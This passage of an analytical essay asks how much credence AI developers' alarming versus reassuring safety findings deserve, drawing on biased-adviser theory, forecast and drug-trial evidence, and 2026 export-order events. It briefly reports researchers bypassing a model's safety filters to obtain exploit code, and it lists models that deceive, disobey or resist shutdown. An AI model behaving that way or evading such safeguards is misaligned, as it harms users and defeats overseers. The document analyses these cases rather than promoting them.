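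The two reports move the reader about equally far in percentage points, nine up or nine down. Odds are a better measure of each report's weight, because a move in percentage points also depends on where the reader started. A reader who started at 50% would go up to 62% after this company's alarm and down to 33% after its reassurance.

The reversal stops when *s* and *i* add up to 1, because dangerous and safe models then get alarming reports equally often and neither kind of report is informative. A developer that suppresses half of its alarms reaches that point at an inflation rate of 50%, which is also where its reassurances would have started to outweigh its alarms. So a reader who believes that a company suppresses at least half of its alarms can keep giving its alarms more weight than its reassurances, however much they think it inflates danger, though that weight may be close to zero.

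### The value of a biased adviser

When *a* + *b* > 1, the developer's usual report is an alarm. Roughly speaking, the less expected report carries more weight, and political scientists reached a similar conclusion about advice to governments. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) models a rational decision-maker who relies on imperfect advice. It shows that, under certain reasonable conditions, such a person should prefer sources that share their own leaning, even when biased advice is no easier to get and no more pleasant to hear. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader a warning that a neutral adviser can't.

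*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) shows why, using a model that builds on Calvert's. A policy-maker is considering a project whose effect could be anything from −10 to +10, with each value equally likely. She leans towards it by 2 points, so she wants it if the effect is above −2. Her adviser knows the effect but also has a leaning, and can only recommend the project or advise against it.

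Advice against a project is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who favours the project. An enthusiast who leans towards it by 8 points will oppose it only if the effect is below −8. If he does, the decision-maker can infer an effect of about −9, and she drops the project. An opponent who leans against it by 8 points will oppose it unless the effect is above +8. The average effect given his opposition is only −1, so she goes ahead anyway.

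A developer that wants to sell its model is like the enthusiast, and an alarming result from its tests is like his rare "no". This comparison depends on the advice model's assumption that everyone knows which way the adviser leans. If a developer also gains from looking powerful, a reader may not know which way it leans.

Advice can be surprising without being useful. If the opponent recommends the project, the policy-maker learns that its effect is above +8, but she would have approved it anyway. In this model, the most useful adviser is the one whose leaning matches hers, because his advice changes at exactly the point where she would want to change her decision.

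Which biased source a reader should consult therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Suppose a test is perfect, but a developer reports half of its alarms as clean results and a campaign group reports half of its clean results as alarms. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and only wants to guess correctly, will be right 90% of the time using the developer's reports. The group's reports don't improve on the 80% they would get by always guessing "safe", because the chance of danger is only 33% even after an alarm. But a reader who thinks missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm should take precautions whenever the chance of danger is above 9%. The developer's reports never change what this reader does, because the chance of danger is still 11% after a clean one. After a clean report from the group, the reader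 can skip the precautions, because the group never calls a dangerous model safe.

### Do people weigh biased reports correctly?

Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested 201 people on a problem with the same structure. A computer drew a ball from a jar, and participants earned a dollar if they guessed its colour correctly in a randomly chosen round. They could first consult a "blue" or a "red" expert. In one version, the jar held eight blue balls and two red ones. Half of the blue experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the others always reported blue. A blue expert is therefore like a developer that has a perfect test but suppresses half of its alarming results. If a blue expert reports red, the ball is certainly red. If he reports blue, the chance that it is blue rises only from 80% to 89%.

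The participants gave too little weight to reports that went against an expert's bias. After a blue expert reported red, they put the chance of blue at 16% on average, when it was zero. This is weaker evidence of undue scepticism than it seems, because every mistake raises the average when the right answer is zero, and the median participant did answer zero. Participants also were not paid for stating accurate beliefs.

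Participants' excess trust in reports that fitted the bias is harder to explain away, because they could have erred in either direction. In a version with six blue balls, where only three in ten blue experts knew the colour, a report of blue should have raised the chance of blue from 60% to 68%, but participants raised it to 80% on average. With eight blue balls they came close to the right figure, so the error is not universal. Still, it suggests that a reader who already discounts a developer's reassurances may not be discounting them enough, particularly when the danger seemed a real possibility beforehand.

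### Reports that never appear

A developer with an alarming result can publish nothing instead of reporting a reassuring one. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) call a false report "bias by commission" and a missing one "bias by omission". Readers should react differently to the two.

Suppose the developer in the example publishes every clean result but only half of its flags, and says nothing about the rest. Its clean results are then as reliable as an honest developer's, and each leaves a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Silence has probability 0.4 if the model is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe, a ratio of 8, so it should worry the reader exactly as much as a published flag.

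Companies also fail to publish for reasons unrelated to the results, which makes a missing report weaker evidence of danger. If 30% of models get no report for such reasons, the chance of danger when a report is missing is 30% instead of 67%. Google published its missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro within a few months, so lateness was at least part of the explanation. A missing report is still some evidence of danger, and a reader who looks only at published findings will overlook it.

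People find this distinction difficult. Charness and colleagues had 344 participants choose between two computerised advisers with opposite biases before guessing a ball's colour. When the advisers could give false reports, the better choice was the one biased towards the more likely colour, and participants chose it 64% of the time. When the advisers could only fail to report, the better choice was the one biased towards the less likely colour, and participants chose it 52% of the time, close to chance. They chose correctly 89% of the time when one adviser was plainly better, so they were not simply confused by the task.

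### When talk costs nothing

The discussion so far has treated the suppression and inflation rates as fixed, but a developer that knows how readers will react may choose its words accordingly, and readers may anticipate that. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this situation. An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message has no direct effect on either side's payoff and nobody can check it, so the receiver can judge its credibility only from what the two sides want.

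Suppose a model's danger level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the reader, perhaps a regulator, sets precautions to match their best estimate of it. The developer doesn't want a disaster, but it would like precautions 10 points lower than the reader would choose. It can't credibly report an exact number, because if the reader believed it, the developer would report 10 points less than the truth, and the reader would soon learn to correct for this.

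A coarser report can still be credible. The developer reports "low" for any danger level up to 70 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator responds to "low" with precautions of 35, the average of that range, and to "high" with precautions of 85. At a danger level of exactly 70, the developer wants precautions of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the two reports. It prefers to report "low" below 70 and "high" above 70, so it has no reason to lie.

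The alarm is more precise here because it narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while the reassurance covers 70. The alarm is credible without anyone paying to make it so, because a developer facing a severe danger would rather have too many precautions than far too few. If the developer wanted precautions 10 points higher than the reader would choose, the cut-off would move to 30, and the reassurance would become the more precise message.

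The further the developer's interests are from the reader's, the less the reader can learn from its reports. If the developer wanted precautions 25 points lower than the reader did, the cut-off would reach 100, and the developer would report "low" whatever it had found, so the reader would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under their assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A reader who thinks a company cares only about sales should therefore learn nothing from its unsupported reassurances.

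A system card contains more than unverifiable claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models, in which senders can lie freely, with models in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. A statement that the remaining risk is low is close to the first case, and a score on a public benchmark that outsiders can rerun is close to the second. Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, list asking additional experts as one way to get more information from a biased expert. Irregular's hacking tests of Astra partly did this, although OpenAI chose the firm.

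## Has the pattern held in fields where it can be measured?

Those calculations rest on invented rates of suppression and inflation, because outsiders can't observe an AI developer's real rates. Other fields have better records. Companies forecast their profits and later publish audited accounts. Drug makers test medicines that universities and governments also test. Exxon's scientists predicted how much the planet would warm, and their predictions can now be compared with measured temperatures.

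Researchers in these fields have asked whether people believe bad news more readily than good news when it comes from a source with a stake in the matter, and whether the bad news is more accurate. Someone reading a system card needs evidence about accuracy, because evidence about belief mostly confirms that many people share the intuition that bad news is more credible.

### Profit forecasts

Managers of American companies often forecast earnings before the accounts are ready. They usually want a high share price, so a forecast above analysts' expectations corresponds to a reassuring test result, and one below them to an alarming result.

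Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, studied how the stock market responded to managers' good-news and bad-news earnings forecasts. Bad-news forecasts always gave investors new information. Good-news forecasts did so only when managers backed them with statements about the future that investors could later check, such as a prediction of next quarter's sales. General optimism, or "soft talk", was not enough. Managers seem to understand this, since they used soft talk about equally often with good and bad news but attached checkable statements more often to good news.

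Not every study finds this gap. Miller (2009), in *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?*, reviewed the research and reported that the early studies found plenty of information in both good and bad news. The two findings may be compatible. If managers usually support good news with checkable detail, good-news forecasts will look credible on average, and the weak ones will show up only when researchers examine them separately, as Hutton and colleagues did.

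Share prices reflect what investors believed. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, also compared forecasts with the earnings companies later reported, which let them measure bias directly. They found bias in both directions when investors would have had trouble detecting it. Companies in financial distress issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, which fits the idea that their managers wanted to keep their jobs. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms issued more pessimistic forecasts than those in less concentrated industries. High profits attract competitors, so a company with few rivals can benefit from a gloomy forecast.

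Investors discounted good news for its optimism straight away, by about the right amount. They took bad news at face value, although its bias was just as predictable, and share prices corrected for that bias only later. Rogers and Stocken found no evidence that bad news was less biased than good news, and concluded that investors should be sceptical of both.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the intuition about AI developers, and its result counts against that intuition. But Rogers and Stocken studied only forecasts that gave a figure or a range, and failing to find a difference in bias does not prove that there is none. A biased forecast can also be informative. If every bad-news forecast were two cents a share too low, investors could still learn from the forecasts which companies were in trouble.

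Bad news can also benefit a manager at the company's expense. Miller notes that managers may time their forecasts to get better terms on share options. An option usually lets its holder buy shares at the price on the day it was granted, so a manager who is about to receive options gains if the price is low that day. An outsider who asked only whether a gloomy forecast hurt the company would miss this motive.

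Audited accounts eventually show whether a manager's forecast was accurate, but AI testing has no equivalent. A manager whose forecast proves misleading risks a lawsuit and a lower share price, which traders call a "liar's discount". A developer that understates a danger may never face similar consequences, because a model can be dangerous for years without anyone misusing it. Managers distorted their forecasts where this was hard to detect, and AI developers' claims are even harder to check, so developers probably have more room to exaggerate either safety or danger.

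### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that decide whether doctors prescribe their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. It expresses each comparison as a risk ratio, where 1.27 means that company-sponsored studies had the outcome 27% more often.

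| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The figures for effectiveness and overall conclusions justify trusting a sponsor's good news somewhat less. The comparison of harms is the closest to a test for danger, but it is also the least certain, because it draws on four papers and its interval is wide enough to include a large effect or none.

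The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies. If AI developers behave similarly, the tables of scores in a system card deserve more trust than the summary at the front.

Ordinary quality checks didn't reveal the difference. Company-sponsored studies were no worse than the others on most checks, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. So a well-designed test is weaker support for a reassuring finding than it seems, because a sponsor can run good tests and still give a slanted picture of a product.

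One innocent explanation is that companies sponsor trials of the drugs they expect to work. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac, a rival company's drug, in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth funded but in only one of the three that it did not. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

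Most of that gap arose because companies tended to publish trials in which their own drug did well. It shrank once Oostrom added the unpublished trials. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had skewed the trials through dosage, length or choice of patients, though they may have done so in ways the data don't record. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, so that outsiders could notice when one went unpublished. Other rules and habits changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

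An AI developer can drop results in the same way, by running a test many times and choosing which run to report. Suppose a developer runs the test from the earlier example, which clears 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, three times and publishes a clean result if it gets one. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of at least one clean run. A reader who initially put the chance of danger at 20% should then lower it to 11% after a clean report, instead of the 5% that a single run would justify. But if all three runs flagged the model and the developer published an alarm, the alarm would almost certainly be right, since a safe model would be flagged all three times only once in a thousand. Real runs share flaws, so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction.

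Unwelcome results from sponsors are rare. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successes more than failures, which would make favourable results more common among the most cited trials than among trials in general.

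Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, disputes that money is to blame, arguing that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that there is no compelling evidence of a systematic error in sponsored results. The objection is fair to the simple comparisons, because Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs and also pick weaker drugs to compare them with. But the matched trials remove both factors, and selective publication is a mechanism. Each published trial could still be sound despite selective publication, which may be why the two sides disagree about whether to call the same literature biased. Doctors who read only the published trials will still overrate the drug.

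This evidence supports doubting good news, which is half of the intuition. It doesn't establish that a sponsor's unfavourable trial is more accurate than an independent one. Drug makers also have simpler motives than AI developers, because a company gains almost nothing from reporting that its antidepressant doesn't work.

### Exxon's private projections

Some companies' own research has contradicted their public reassurances. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists had produced 12 of them with models they built or ran themselves.

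Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with what later happened. On average, the company's scientists forecast 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government researchers. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel declared in 1995 that it had been detected.

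In public, the company cast doubt on all of this. A 1988 memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2004 the company, by then ExxonMobil, still said that scientific uncertainties made it difficult to judge the human role in climate change. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told an audience that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because the models were not good enough. In 1982, Exxon's scientists had projected a difference of 1.3°C.

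Supran and Oreskes have an interest of their own, as they disclose: they have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns to sell off shares in them. But anyone can check their finding by comparing the old graphs with the temperature record. ExxonMobil replied, as quoted in *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, that its understanding had developed along with that of the wider scientific community. That is compatible with the finding that its scientists knew about as much as other scientists did.

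So the alarming findings were accurate and the reassurances were not. But this is only one company, and it became famous because its scientists were right. An internal warning that turned out to be wrong would be unlikely to attract lawsuits or historians, so the case can't show how often internal warnings are correct. The company's projections were about as accurate as those of independent scientists, as one would expect from competent people reporting honestly.

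The audience also differed. The scientists wrote the seven memos for colleagues and managers, whom they had no reason to frighten for publicity, whereas developers write system cards for the public. The closest equivalent to an Exxon memo would be what the testers told their managers before anyone drafted the card, and outsiders almost never see that.

### What audiences believe

Newspaper endorsements of presidential candidates provide a natural experiment in trust, because readers know roughly which way their newspaper leans. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2009), a draft of a paper published in 2011, uses daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American elections. About 12% of the 32,014 respondents were interviewed after their newspaper announced its endorsement. Chiang and Knight used each newspaper's ownership and its readers' politics to estimate how likely it was to endorse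 the Democrat, then compared readers' voting intentions before and after the endorsement.

The *New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and its endorsement of Al Gore persuaded less than 1% of its readers. The *Dallas Morning News*, with a 17% chance of backing the Democrat, was no more persuasive in endorsing George W. Bush. The endorsements from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* were surprising, and each persuaded about 3% of readers to switch. When Chiang and Knight ignored the papers' leanings and treated all endorsements alike, they found no significant effect.

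The results fit the theory of biased advice, in which a recommendation carries more weight when it goes against the adviser's leaning. But the evidence is not strong. When the analysis allowed for different trends in opinion among readers of credible and less credible endorsements, the estimated effect grew but was no longer statistically significant.

Readers of a system card have a harder job than newspaper readers, because a developer's leaning can vary with its audience. A newspaper's leaning falls on a left-right scale, and its past endorsements are on record.

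Psychologists have found the same habit in the laboratory. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had schoolchildren read arguments about the power of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he wanted weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he wanted stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken reported in 1978 that students were more convinced by a politician's speech about industrial pollution when his position was not what his background or audience had led them to expect. They also separated two suspicions that a listener may have. Speaking against interest helps mainly with the suspicion that the speaker knows better and won't say so, and less with the suspicion that the speaker's own view of the facts is skewed.

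These experiments measure only belief. The researchers wrote the arguments and chose whose name to attach, so the criminal's case for stronger courts was no truer than if someone else had made it. A bad argument attributed in the same way would also have become more convincing.

We can't judge accuracy from Chiang and Knight's voters either, because there is no agreed measure of which candidate would have made the better president. Only the forecasts, the drug trials and the Exxon projections can be checked against an outside standard. Of the three, only the forecasts let us test whether bad news was more accurate than good news from the same kind of source, and they provide no evidence that it was.

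### Damaging claims that were false

Innocent people sometimes confess to murder, though few statements could do them more harm. According to the Innocence Project, a legal charity, more than a quarter of the convictions overturned by DNA testing in the United States involved a false confession. This share doesn't measure how often confessions are false, because it covers only wrongful convictions, mostly for murder and rape, in cases where usable DNA had survived. The share could be high even if most confessions were true, because a false confession readily persuades a jury to convict.

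The figure does undermine the idea that nobody would say something so harmful to themselves unless it were true. Suspects confess to end an interrogation, or because someone has convinced them that they will be convicted anyway and that cooperating will help. Confessing brings immediate relief, while the punishment is distant and uncertain. Developers are not under that kind of pressure, but they too can prefer a quick admission to a long inquiry, because announcing that a danger can't be ruled out may take less time than the laboratory studies that would settle the question.

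Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq had something to gain from looking dangerous. The weapons inspector Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons after the war, concluded in his 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991. He also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted other countries, above all Iran, which had fought a long war against him, to remain unsure whether Iraq still had them. Duelfer's account of Hussein's motives relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, who had their own reasons to shape the story.

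Iraq's evasiveness prolonged the UN sanctions imposed after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait and later helped bring on the American-led invasion, so outsiders could easily reason that a government with nothing to hide would have cleared the matter up. They overlooked whom the ambiguity was meant for. Iraq had also told the United Nations that it no longer had banned weapons. This denial was true, although it was self-serving and came from a government that had lied about the same subject before. Anyone who followed the rule of doubting reassurances and trusting signs of danger would have misjudged both the denial and the evasiveness.

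A finding that a danger cannot be ruled out is the closest thing in AI testing to that ambiguity. But developers usually publish scores with such a finding, while Iraq offered nothing comparable that other governments were willing to accept.

### Where the difference should be largest

The evidence favours giving bad news extra credence when reporting it clearly hurts the source and the corresponding good news can't be checked. A failed trial hurts a drug maker's standing with regulators, doctors and investors, and drug makers' favourable results deserve the discount that researchers recommend. Bad news doesn't clearly hurt companies in concentrated industries, and their gloomy forecasts were too pessimistic. It didn't clearly hurt Iraq's government either, because the government had an enemy to deter.

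The other condition is whether outsiders can check the reassuring result. In Hutton and colleagues' study, investors stopped ignoring good news once managers included something checkable, so the gap in credence should narrow as a developer provides more that outsiders can verify. OpenAI's finding that Astra fell below the High level for AI research is hard to verify. Nobody outside the company can rerun one of the tests behind it, which used bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, so readers have to treat the result much as investors treated soft talk. A clean score on a public test, published with the prompts and number of attempts, could deserve as much belief as an alarming result.

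## Which findings of danger cost a developer, and which ones pay?

Alarming results differ greatly in how much they hurt the AI developer that publishes them. A company that reports its model is good at hacking also shows programmers that the model understands software extremely well. Customers find nothing appealing in a report that users can talk the model out of its safety rules.

### What each kind of finding earns

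Of the dangers a developer can report, hacking is the best advertisement for its model, because it is so close to programming. To break into a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and find a flaw. Companies pay for the same skills when they want their own bugs found. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the model's hacking ability came from general improvements, without specialised training. A developer that makes its model better at programming will tend to make it better at hacking too, and can hardly report one skill without implying the other.

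Other findings of danger do less to help a developer sell its model. A model that knows a lot of virology might interest drug companies, but a developer that blocks most sensitive biology questions can't sell much of that knowledge. Evidence of deception is worse for sales, since a business that might let a model manage its accounts doesn't want one that hides what it is doing. Attackers can also learn from a report of failed safeguards that there is a way in.

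| Alarming finding | Who may reward it | Who may punish it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good at hacking | Customers who buy programming or security work, investors, the press | Governments that can restrict the model |
| The model can do AI research | Investors hoping for faster progress | Governments, and a public afraid of losing control |
| The model could help someone make a weapon | A few customers and investors impressed by its knowledge | Governments, courts, the public |
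| The model deceives or disobeys | Researchers and recruits who value candour | Customers who want to delegate work to it |
| The safeguards fail | Almost nobody | Customers, governments, courts |
| The model has caused real harm | Nobody | All of them |

Developers have the most reason to inflate findings near the top of this table and to suppress those near the bottom. The possibility of inflation makes alarming results less credible, while the possibility of suppression mostly does the same to reassuring ones. So a company's admission of a serious incident is believable, but a company reporting no incidents gives little reassurance.

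### Who is listening

Customers dislike many of the precautions that follow an alarming finding. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos technology, for 30 days so it can investigate misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that this policy "carries real costs" with customers, and that many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad.

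Investors want a powerful model and fear anything that would stop the company from selling it. The campaigner Max Tegmark, quoted in DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about AI that improves itself, then boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Tegmark wants AI development to slow down, so he isn't neutral. The two messages are also compatible, and a company might well believe both.

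Warnings also attract staff. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He resigned that September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, though he thought the risk from current models was low. A company that recruits people who take such dangers seriously will struggle to exaggerate them to those recruits for long, because some of them run the tests.

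Coxon's resignation also showed that warnings can hurt developers politically. His posts drew 142 million views, and both Democrats and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had been one of the loudest advocates of racing China, called for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The companies were worried that the public already disliked AI. In April, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric as they faced personal attacks, as Angelo reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026). That would be an odd request if he thought frightening people was good for business.

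### Marketing by fear

His own chief executive, Sam Altman, had said something close to the opposite the same month. Asked about Mythos on a podcast, Altman called it "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on someone's head, according to *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), a Financial Times analysis reprinted by Ars Technica.

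Others make the same argument more broadly. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". The article also covers the complaint that such talk hides the harm the industry already does to workers and the environment. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "ridiculous fear-mongering". David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, has long accused Anthropic of using fear for political advantage.

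Some of these critics have interests too. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and four months after he made the remark, his company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. If such announcements are marketing, then that one was too. Sacks wants AI development to go faster. Bender isn't competing for customers, and the other critics' interests don't make them wrong.

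The critics describe at least two motives, which would produce different warnings. A company that wants to look powerful would exaggerate abilities that sell, such as hacking. It would gain much less from reporting that its model had tried to resist being shut down, although some investors might find even that impressive. The hype explanation therefore fits the findings at the top of the table much better than those at the bottom.

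A company that wants to shape regulation would warn about the whole industry and about future models, and would propose rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals. Anthropic has done some of this. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block the release of models that outside testing shows to be too dangerous. Later that month Anthropic promised the US government early access to its models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing, and asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. A small company would struggle to match those promises. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis of that month's events, raises the concern that such a system could let only a few models through. Still, admitting that your own safeguards fail is a poor way to shape regulation in your favor, because the regulator may start with you.

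Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argues in *Dear AI Companies* that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building AI, and if they don't, they are profiting from other people's anxiety. But a company could believe its warnings and also believe that its rivals would keep building AI if it stopped. That second belief is convenient for the company, but it may still be sincere.

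There is decent evidence that many of these warnings are sincere. Coxon, a former employee who had just accused Anthropic of recklessness, still told the Wall Street Journal that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect from competition. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer think their strongest models can be safely released. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has described researchers at the labs as believing what they say about their technology. He also thinks that talk of doom overshadows more immediate risks (Mills, *AI doomsday hype is “stealing all the attention” from immediate threats*, 2026). People who call the warnings marketing tend to overlook the possibility that they are both sincere and unhelpful.

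### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 complicates the idea that warnings are free advertising. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

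The alarming finding behind the order came from outside the company. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them.

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon usable, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. Both accounts were self-serving, since Anthropic had a product to restore and Sacks was defending an administration he had worked for. Anthropic's account is easier to check because the company named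 the models, but only someone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

The order cost Anthropic more than just 18 days of sales. Fable came back with a stricter filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that the model had got worse. Business customers had also learned that a government could take the product away overnight. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." The order also saved Anthropic some money, because both models were expensive to run and the company was subsidising their use.

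### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

LeCun thought so, writing, "One reaps what one sows." To examine the question, the Financial Times searched official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive for terms such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned". In 2026, 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 for OpenAI.

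Anthropic used "risk" 336 times, "vulnerability" 128 times and "safeguard" 121 times, while OpenAI used them 30, 10 and 33 times. The gap is large enough that Anthropic surely does talk about risk more, but a word count can't distinguish an alarming finding from a reassuring one. A company may write "safeguard" to admit that one failed or to promote one that works. Mythos finds vulnerabilities, so that word is often part of a product description. These two words make up 43% of Anthropic's total for the three. The count also ended in June, before OpenAI's announcements about Astra.

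It is also weak evidence about what caused the order. By the same measure, Anthropic's language was about twice as heavy with risk in the same period of 2023, and no ban followed. By 2026 the models had become much better at hacking. OpenAI had used few of these words, yet the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export order.

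I think the warnings mattered in a narrower way than LeCun suggests. A flaw in a model's filters is only worrying if the model can do something dangerous without them, and Anthropic had publicly said that its model could. It described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable was the same model with filters. While the filters seemed to hold, the claim about hacking brought attention and customers. Once Amazon's researchers got past the filters, the same claim gave the government a reason to act. A finding about a model's abilities can therefore attract customers at first and become a liability once someone finds that the safeguards can be bypassed.

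A statement counts as against the speaker's interest only if the speaker could foresee the harm when making it. In April 2026, Anthropic might not have expected that describing a model as dangerous could help get it banned. By August every developer knew this could happen, and OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra anyway. That makes OpenAI's alarm somewhat more credible than it would have been in the spring.

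### Admissions that buy trust

A developer may also admit something unflattering so that readers will believe the reassurances next to it. The economist Wioletta Dziuda modelled this behaviour in *Strategic Argumentation* (2011). In her model, an expert wants a listener to choose a particular option. The expert can't invent arguments but can leave them out, and the listener doesn't know how many there are. Some experts are honest and disclose everything. A biased expert who mentioned only favourable points would give himself away, so he includes some unfavourable ones to pass for honest.

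An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose 100 developers publish every bad result they get, and another 100 publish only those that suit them. In each group, 10 developers have no bad results, 30 have one, 30 have two and 30 have three.

If the self-interested developers all admitted nothing, 110 system cards would report no bad results, and their developers would be hiding 180, or about 1.6 per card. A card that admitted one bad result could only come from an honest developer, which would have exactly one. So a developer with three bad results would look better if it admitted one than if it admitted none.

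As more developers admit just one bad result, that admission becomes less impressive. The incentive to make it disappears when 30 of the 90 self-interested developers with bad results admit one (ten from each of the three sizes of problem) and the other 60 admit none. A reader should then expect an average of 1.5 bad results whether a card is spotless or contains one admission. All the admissions are true, but a third of the cards with exactly one omit at least one other bad result, so a single admission gives no assurance about the rest of the card. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly concluded that Harris's admission about the cocaine in his suitcases did not make the rest of his statement more credible.

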